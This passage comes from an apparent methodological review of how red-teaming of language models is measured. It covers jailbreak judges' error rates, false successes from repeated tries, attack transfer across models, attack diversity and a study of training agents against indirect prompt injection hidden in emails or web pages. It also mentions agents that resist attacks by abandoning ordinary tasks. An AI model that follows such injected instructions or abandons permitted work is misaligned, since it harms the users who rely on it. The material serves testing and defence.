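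The paper's first author assigned all the human labels. Without a second labeller, there is no way to tell how often another careful reader would have disagreed. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference point, not as the truth. Many of the disputed replies concern fake news, and a labeller with a different sense of humour might judge them differently, changing several rows of the table.

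### How well judges match people

Two measures describe a judge's errors better than its accuracy does. Precision is the share of counted successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge counts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 replies that three people had labelled for HarmBench. About 270 of them, or 45%, were harmful by majority vote. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate that each judge would have reported:

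| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

On identical replies, the reported success rate ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on how the replies were judged. The three model judges were usually right when they counted a success, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful replies. All three were small models using one untuned prompt, so the results are stronger evidence against such judges than against model judges in general. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers had assembled these replies to check it. Features of a reply that have nothing to do with harm can also mislead judges.

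Judges that use larger models agree with human labels more often. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five judging methods on the same 27-billion-parameter model and also tested HarmBench's classifier. StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of one collection and 93.0% of another. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, did best, with 92.3% and 95.2%. JADES's developers built the first collection, but JADES also led on the second, which came from a different team.

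A judge can be right most of the time and still count many false successes. In the second collection, only 73 of 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that labeled every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it counted about 85 successes, of which about 30 were false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) gives the harshest assessment. It compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to red-team attacks and reports that the judges did little better than chance. People rated 1,437 of the replies (22%) as harmful. The paper gives this figure as 78%, but it evidently swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, because it also reports that the most common human rating was the lowest.

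The coin-flip result comes partly from how the team chose the replies. To save money, it sent people only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, and then compared the other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT every time would flag them all and score exactly 50%. The result means that once one judge has counted an attack as a success, running another of these four adds very little information about whether the success is real. It doesn't mean that judges are useless on ordinary replies, most of which are easy refusals.

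### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

A published comparison of two attacks breaks the first condition. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 replies to choose from for each request and the second had one. If each reply independently has even a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two other attacks by changing the number of replies each could use and, for one of them, the number of separate searches. One attack's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the other's rose from 32% to 66%.

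The second condition can fail even when two tests use the same requests, number of tries and judge. Suppose a judge has recall *r*, wrongly counts a share *f* of harmless replies (its false-positive rate), and marks one reply per request. If the true success rate is *α*, the judge will on average report

$$r\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from both. The judge reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures require different kinds of error:

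| | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge more readily counts its replies as successful attacks. This could happen if B explains at length why it won't help, while A refuses in one sentence. Equal accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough. The judge has to make the same kinds of mistake about both, or the tester has to measure the mistakes and correct for them.

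Chouldechova and colleagues found that, in another team's results, the choice of judge reversed which model looked safer. A judge based on fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge gave it 64% and 36%. We can't tell from these figures alone which judge was right, and both may have been wrong.

Some comparisons still hold. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables refusal inside the model, and all eight evaluators gave it a higher success rate than the suffix search, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference that large holds up when the evaluator changes, unlike the difference of a few points between the two Llama models.

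### Why rare successes are mostly false

A judge that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the successes it counts if real successes are rare. Take 1,000 replies, of which 20 (2%) really break a rule. The judge misses 10% of the real successes and wrongly counts 5% of the harmless replies:

- It counts 18 of the 20 real successes.
- It also counts 49 of the 980 harmless replies.
- It reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7%.

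About 73% of the counted successes (49 of 67) are false, and the reported rate is more than three times the true one. The same judge does much better against a weaker target:

| True success rate | Reported rate | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

As developers make their models safer, a judge with unchanged error rates becomes less trustworthy. The reported attack success rate also understates the improvement. If a developer cut the true rate from 20% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 22% to 6.7%.

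Cruder judges are less accurate. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful request. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching judges supplied with most such tools catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly count about 30% of harmless replies as successes. If 2% of attacks actually succeeded, such a judge would report a 31% success rate, and 94% of its reported successes would be false.

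If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{r-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

When successes are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the corrected estimate a lot. Assuming a rate of 4% would give an estimated success rate of 3.1%, while assuming 6% would give 0.8%. People would have to label about 500 harmless replies to estimate a 5% false-positive rate with a standard error of one percentage point.

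Gao proposes a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the example above, this gives 1.8%, which leaves out only the two successes that the judge missed. But the precision has to be measured on the test in question. Gao measured a precision of 0.84 for HarmBench's classifier on a set of replies in which 45% were harmful. If the true success rate were 2% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.11. The reported success rate would be nearly 18%, and multiplying by 0.84 would lower it only to about 15%.

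### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

These calculations assume one reply per request, but most pipelines try many times and stop when the judge counts a success. Suppose the shop assistant never breaks its rule, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of its replies. The chance of at least one false success in twenty independent tries is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

A tester with 100 requests would report about 64 successes against an assistant that had never failed. The actual figure would usually be lower because a judge's mistakes are not independent. It may misjudge nearly every reply to one request and none to another. But even a small false-positive rate per reply can account for most of the reported successes when they are counted per request.

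Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, sending Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack. On a single try, none of their three judges had counted any success. After 100 tries, phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, a classifier for 80% of them, and their StrongREJECT-style judge for 50%. One of the team also checked informally by hand and found about 42%. This suggests that more than half of the successes counted by phrase matching were false, but that repeating a request does sometimes produce a real one.

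A search that learns from its judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge tends to wrongly count long replies full of words from the request as successes, the search will keep and refine prompts that produce such replies, because a judge's error and a target's failure give it the same signal. CognitiveAttack had this problem during training, when its reward came from the same kind of judge as its final score.

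Schwinn and colleagues found signs of both effects. Best-of-N, one of the attacks they audited, makes small random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team corrected for the judge's precision. Across attacks that revise a prompt step by step, people did not rate the flagged replies from later steps as consistently more harmful than those from earlier ones.

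Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report a success rate of 100% on all 36 targets. Their search revises prompts until its judge accepts a reply, and the same judge determines the final result. As they acknowledge, 100% means the search found a reply its judge accepted within the allowed number of rounds. One request took 5,589 queries, so even a very accurate judge had many chances to make a mistake.

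The researchers checked their judge by having two other models judge 365 saved replies, and concluded that their own judge was the strictest of the three. But according to the key in their table, it was the most lenient, counting 237 successes, compared with 223 for Mistral's model and 189 for GPT-4. If the key is reversed, the totals become 128, 142 and 176, which would support their conclusion. However, they aimed for a sample in which 70% of the replies were successes, and 237 of 365 (65%) is much closer to that than 128 (35%). Until they resolve the contradiction, the check can't show whether another judge would have raised or lowered the success rate.

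### Checks that help

Nguyen and colleagues recommend scoring the final results with a different judge from the one that guides the search. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) takes this approach, using a fast judge to guide the search and a panel of five models from different companies to review each apparent success. An attack counts only if at least four of the five agree. An earlier panel had three members, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it reviewed, so an attack usually needed only one vote from the other two to count. Testers should therefore publish how often each panel member confirms an attack.

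A second judge can correct only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the first. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, and the average of the judges' scores was not clearly closer to the human ratings. The six models that upheld nearly all of the verdicts in CART's peer audit could have shared errors too.

Human labels are the best protection against a judge's errors. A tester needs them on counted successes to measure the judge's precision, and on counted failures to find the successes it missed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, sampled equal numbers of counted successes and failures for two judges. People agreed with one judge on 94% of the sample and with the other on 98%, and every disagreement was a false success. Because counted successes made up only half of each sample, the share of them that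 were false was twice the overall disagreement rate, or about 12% for the first judge and about 4% for the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these errors separately for each target and each attack, because an average can hide differences that reverse a ranking. This requires more labels, but the tester can concentrate them on the attacks counted as successes, which are usually few.

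Another protection is to collect several counted successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 27% of counted successes are real, as in the example with a 2% true rate, a single counted success is weak evidence that the target can fail. With five, the chance that at least one is real is 79% if the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues recommend this approach, and it gives a human checker more to examine.

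A stricter version requires several counted successes before the request counts. With twenty tries and a 5% false-positive rate per try, requiring three successes instead of one lowers the chance of a false result from 64% to 8%. But it would also discard most requests on which the assistant really does fail one time in twenty. If the assistant must never break a particular rule, the tester should examine every counted success instead.

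The tester can also check the whole procedure. For the shop, the tester would take replies that people have already marked as harmless, put them in groups of twenty as if each group answered one request, and run the judge and the counting rule on them. Any success counted this way is false. Unlike measuring the judge on single replies, this check tests the judge as the pipeline uses it. It doesn't account for a search's ability to steer towards replies that the judge gets wrong.

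A final comparison is to try the unchanged request as many times as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 to each of 160 unchanged requests, using highly random settings, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that was judged a success. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Some of the 83% may be false successes, since random settings produce strange text. The comparison is still useful because repeated tries and many of the same judging errors also raise the success rate of unchanged requests. An attack has to beat that rate before its success can be attributed to its wording.

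## Whether an attack works again and whether many attacks are different

Suppose the judge is right and the shop assistant really did promise a refund date. The tester then knows only that one message worked once. The message may fail when someone sends it again, or when the shop updates the assistant. Another run of the pipeline may not find it at all. And if the pipeline found a thousand such messages, they may all exploit one fault. Each of these possibilities needs its own test:

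| Question | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack work again? | The random choices behind the reply | The message and the target |
| Does it work elsewhere? | The target or its version | The message |
| Would the pipeline find as much again? | The whole run, from the first prompt | The roles, instructions, requests and target |
| Do the attacks differ from one another? | Nothing, since the tester compares attacks already found | Everything |

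### One attack, fifty tries

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can draw a promise one time and a refusal the next. The repeat success rate is the share of repeated runs of one unchanged attack that succeed against the same target. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured it in three steps:

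1. The attacker writes *n* different attacks.
2. The target receives each attack *m* times, word for word, in a new conversation each time.
3. The judge marks every reply, and the share of successes among an attack's *m* replies is its repeat success rate.

The experiment ran each of 384 attacks 50 times, for a total of 19,200 runs. GPT-4o filled all three roles at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of randomness in its output. Most attacks had success rates near zero, but some succeeded much more often. Fifty repeats are enough to separate these groups but not to rank similar attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so its measured rate could easily be 24% or 36%.

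Suppose a message gets a refund date from the shop assistant 30% of the time, and each try is independent:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does one message get a date? | | 30% |
| How often does a single test miss the fault? | 1 − 0.3 | 70% |
| How often does at least one of ten tries work? | 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> | 97% |
| How often do all ten work? | 0.3<sup>10</sup> | 0.0006% |

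A shop can use the 30% to estimate how many customers who ask once will get a wrong promise. The 97% is more relevant if a single wrong promise would be costly and customers can keep asking. After a developer tries to fix the fault, one failed attack is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the attack would fail 70% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The chance of an unbroken run of failures without a working fix falls below 5% only at the ninth attempt.

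Averaging the success rates of all the attacks gives the ordinary success rate per attempt, but this average can hide large differences. For example, two attackers both average 10% if every attack from attacker A works 10% of the time, while one in ten of attacker B's attacks always works and the rest never do.

| Test | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, sent once | 10% | 10% |
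| Ten different attacks, sent once each: at least one works | 65% | 65% |
| One attack chosen at random, sent ten times: at least one works | 65% | 10% |
| An attack that has already worked, sent again | 10% | 100% |

Freenor and colleagues argue that when two attackers have the same average success rate, the one with more high-rate attacks has successes that are easier to discover. This is true for someone who can identify the good attacks and reuse them, but the other attacker is better for someone who picks one attack and keeps repeating it.

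The team also used the rates to improve the attacker's instructions. It paired attacks with similar meanings but very different rates, and had a model write ten additions to the instructions based on the differences between them. The addition with the highest average rate improved on the original instructions. It also beat the best of ten additions based on single tries, which suggests that repeated runs contain extra information. Each was the best of ten, so both had the same chance of benefiting from luck.

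In this experiment the judge's verdicts were random too, so part of the variation may come from the judge. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, the extra verdicts made no difference, so the drop came from inconsistent verdicts and doesn't show that the attacks worked only some of the time. To measure the target's variation, a tester should keep the judge as consistent as possible and have the target write a new reply on every try.

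### Another model or a later version

An attack that works reliably on one model may fail on another. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle payments, replayed the same attacks on 14 models. At its three middle difficulty levels, 83 of 2,809 attacks got an unauthorized payment from at least one model. Of these, 43 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five.

These counts imply that an attack that beat one model had about a 9% chance of beating any particular one of the others. That is low, but it is about 25 times the 0.36% success rate of all attacks across all models, so an attack that works on one model is worth trying on another. Some of the overlap may come from a few weak models that many attacks could beat. The counts cover only completed payments, and *APort Vault* reports that attacks that got a model to request a payment carried over far more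 readily.

Switching or upgrading models may protect a company from a known attack without making it safer overall, because other attacks may work on the new model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* sent each of those two models about 50,000 prompts disguised by fixed rules. Only 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Two methods that write new prompts for each request succeeded on 5.76% and 2.72% of attempts. Against Fable 5.1, the newest model tested, the same two methods succeeded on 8.19% of attempts. A developer who replayed only old prompts would have missed most of the remaining weaknesses.

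*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success usually fell with each release, most clearly within one family. But some smaller models resisted attacks because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions and gave incoherent answers, so low success doesn't always mean strong safeguards. An attack that failed on one of these models may therefore work on a later version that follows instructions better.

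### The whole pipeline again

Rerunning a pipeline makes every random choice again, including which attacks it writes and which early successes it follows. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attack methods with five random seeds, the starting points for those choices. For most configurations, the highest and lowest success rates were at most 20 percentage points apart, but for one the gap was 50 points. Each run used only ten requests, so a 20-point gap is a difference of two requests. If each request had an independent 80% chance of success, the gap between the highest and lowest of five runs would typically be larger than that by chance alone. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether most of these methods are stable.

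*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports large differences between runs of its automated search, and suggests that several independent runs would find more than a single long one. CART's experiment ran each pair of attacker and judge only once.

A tester can easily underestimate this variation by treating every attack as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the shop runs its pipeline five times with 200 tests each, and the assistant fails 8%, 22%, 11%, 30% and 14% of them. The average is 17%. Pooling all 1,000 tests gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which makes the result look precise. But the five rates have a standard deviation *s* of 8.9 points, and the standard error based on *R* runs is

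$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}=\frac{8.9}{\sqrt5}\approx4.0$$

The 95% interval from the runs extends about 11 points either way, compared with 2.3 for the pooled tests. More tests within each run would not narrow the wider interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs.

### How thousands of prompts can share one weakness

Attacks can differ in their wording, their strategy or the weakness they exploit. A weakness here is a fault in the target that a single repair would remove.

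Suppose the shop's pipeline puts a deadline in every message. With ten products, ten reasons for the deadline, ten greetings and five languages, it can write 5,000 different messages that all use the same strategy. Another attacker might ask the assistant to create a calendar entry for the refund. This is a new strategy, but it may exploit the same weakness. If the shop's instructions include a sentence giving four days as the average refund time, the assistant may be adding four days to today's date in both cases. Removing that sentence would then stop both kinds of attack.

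Differences in wording are the easiest to measure, because a program can count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Counting different strategies requires a set of categories. *AutoPI* (2026) describes earlier systems that try to fill every cell in a grid of risks and attack styles. It also notes that existing lists of techniques have overlapping categories, so the count depends on how someone sorts the attacks. To count weaknesses, the tester has to repair one suspected fault in the target, rerun every attack, and see which ones stop working.

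In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work. Rewarding variety helps only if the measure of variety is hard to satisfy with superficial changes. For example, an attacker can increase the distance between two texts by adding irrelevant sentences to one of them.

A search can score well for variety and still be narrow. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for six kinds of failure, including data leaks and misuse of tools. Their full system had one rule that kept prompts different from each other and a second that required it to cover the categories.

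| Version | Weaknesses found | Categories covered | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity rule | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage rule | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |

Without the coverage rule, the count and the diversity score hardly changed, but the system missed four of the six categories. A tester looking only at those two numbers would have thought the search was almost as good.

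### Did training on more attacks make agents weaker?

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on a larger collection of attacks had left AI agents easier to hijack. The article draws on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads.

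The team used two existing attackers that learn through reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked the same models on 560 practice tasks, and the team saved every attack that worked. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then trained separate copies of the model to resist each set of attacks.

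The trained agents faced three kinds of attack not seen in training, on 40 tasks from another benchmark. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three worked, and also includes PIPETTE, the team's own system. "Imitation" means training on examples of correct behaviour.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
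| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but in three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. This doesn't mean that training made the agents easier to hijack than they were before. According to Zorz, the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

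Most of the evidence comes from the first row. The other differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. If the results for the two agents were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 to 11 about one time in ten. The study gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection always produces a stronger agent, but it doesn't establish that it usually produces a weaker one.

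He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Both attackers had measures to encourage varied wording or randomness in the text, but an attacker could satisfy these while reusing a strategy. To measure how varied the strategies were, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. A program then broke these descriptions into a smaller set of recurring components. Another model rated how well the components explained a new attack, giving a score *E* from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

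If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its collection should explain unseen attacks better as it grows. RL-Hammer's score for one set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early too. PIPETTE reached about 0.60 and 0.77. It gives its attacker an additional reward of

$$\text{success}\times(1-E)$$

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A successful attack that the known components explain completely earns nothing extra, while one they can't explain earns the full amount. Every 25 steps, the system adds new strategies to the components, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward for the same discovery.

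PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest agent in all four comparisons. They also formed the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B, so size alone is not harmful. The results are consistent with variety of strategy being important, but the three collections also differed in size and in how the attackers chose their tasks. Training on equally large random samples from each collection would separate these explanations. The team has not checked its strategy ratings against human ones and doesn't claim that low variety was the only cause.

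An agent can also resist attacks by completing fewer tasks of any kind. After imitation training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, Llama-8B completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, so some of its apparent resistance may come from abandoning tasks. PIPETTE's full method adds training that rewards the agent for ignoring hidden instructions while finishing the user's task, and the resulting agents kept almost all of their ability on ordinary tasks.

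Training on automated attacks can work well at a much larger scale. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacker it announced in July 2026, to train its production models. GPT-5.6 Sol then had one sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red trained against defenders that improved along with it. This gave it an advantage over a fixed collection of attacks, because it couldn't rely for long on a trick that the defenders had learned to resist.

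### People and pipelines on equal terms

Whether automated attackers outperform people depends on what the comparison holds equal. Wei and colleagues gave their system and a group of three human experts the same number of queries against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The system found 47 confirmed weaknesses, and the experts found 12. The published efficiency figures imply a limit of 1,000 prompts, which a program can easily use up, but three people may run out of time or ideas first. The system also started from examples of the six categories used to count the results, which may have helped it cover them.

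*The Attacker Moves Second* reported a different result on 29 scenarios involving hidden instructions. The automated search succeeded on 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all 29, but usually several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran once on each. It is fairer to compare the search with the three individuals who attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is still uneven because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

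Larger studies have less control over how much effort attackers make. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and those users may have been more skilled or persistent. When manual attacks worked, they often solved a challenge about five times faster than automated ones.

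The Decoder reports an even larger gap for GPT-Red, which found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Much of the gap could come from the number of attempts, since a program can make far more than people can. That speed is an advantage for a company deciding what to use, but it doesn't show that the program writes better attacks.

These results support using both people and automated methods. In Wei and colleagues' test, the experts found no failures in one of the six categories, where the system found five. In the competition, people broke every scenario that the search failed to break.

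### Why failures found are not a failure rate

A pipeline that pursues weaknesses deliberately tests the messages most likely to cause a failure. Ordinary users don't, which is why Zhang and colleagues warn against reading CART's results as failure rates in real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats red teaming as a search for the query with the highest chance of drawing out a particular behaviour. The failure rate for users is an average over everything they send:

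$$\text{failure rate for users}=\sum_x u_x p_x$$

Here *u<sub>x</sub>* is the share of users' messages that are of kind *x*, and *p<sub>x</sub>* is the chance that such a message causes a failure. Suppose the shop assistant often gives a refund date when a customer mentions a deadline:

| Kind of message | Chance of failure | Share of customers' messages | Share of the search's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
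| Mentions a deadline | 30% | 2% | 80% |
| Anything else | 0.1% | 98% | 20% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.7%** | **24%** |

The search worked as intended, finding the fault and concentrating on it. But its 24% rate is more than thirty times the rate that customers experience. The shop could reweight the search's results if it knew how often customers mention deadlines. The resulting estimate would still be unreliable, because an attacker's messages about deadlines may trigger the fault more often than a typical customer's. A random sample of real conversations would give a better estimate.

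Such a sample is a poor way to find rare faults. If it contains *n* independent conversations and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With 300 conversations, that limit is about 1%, so a shop could still have about 100 failures a month among its 10,000 conversations.

This limit applies only to messages like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* tried a fixed attack template on GPT-5 Mini in 80 scenarios, and it never succeeded. If those results had been a random sample of all possible attacks, the success rate would probably have been below 4%. The adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, with a median of 58 queries in the ones where it succeeded. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a successful attack either, because a stronger attacker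 or one with a larger budget may still find one.
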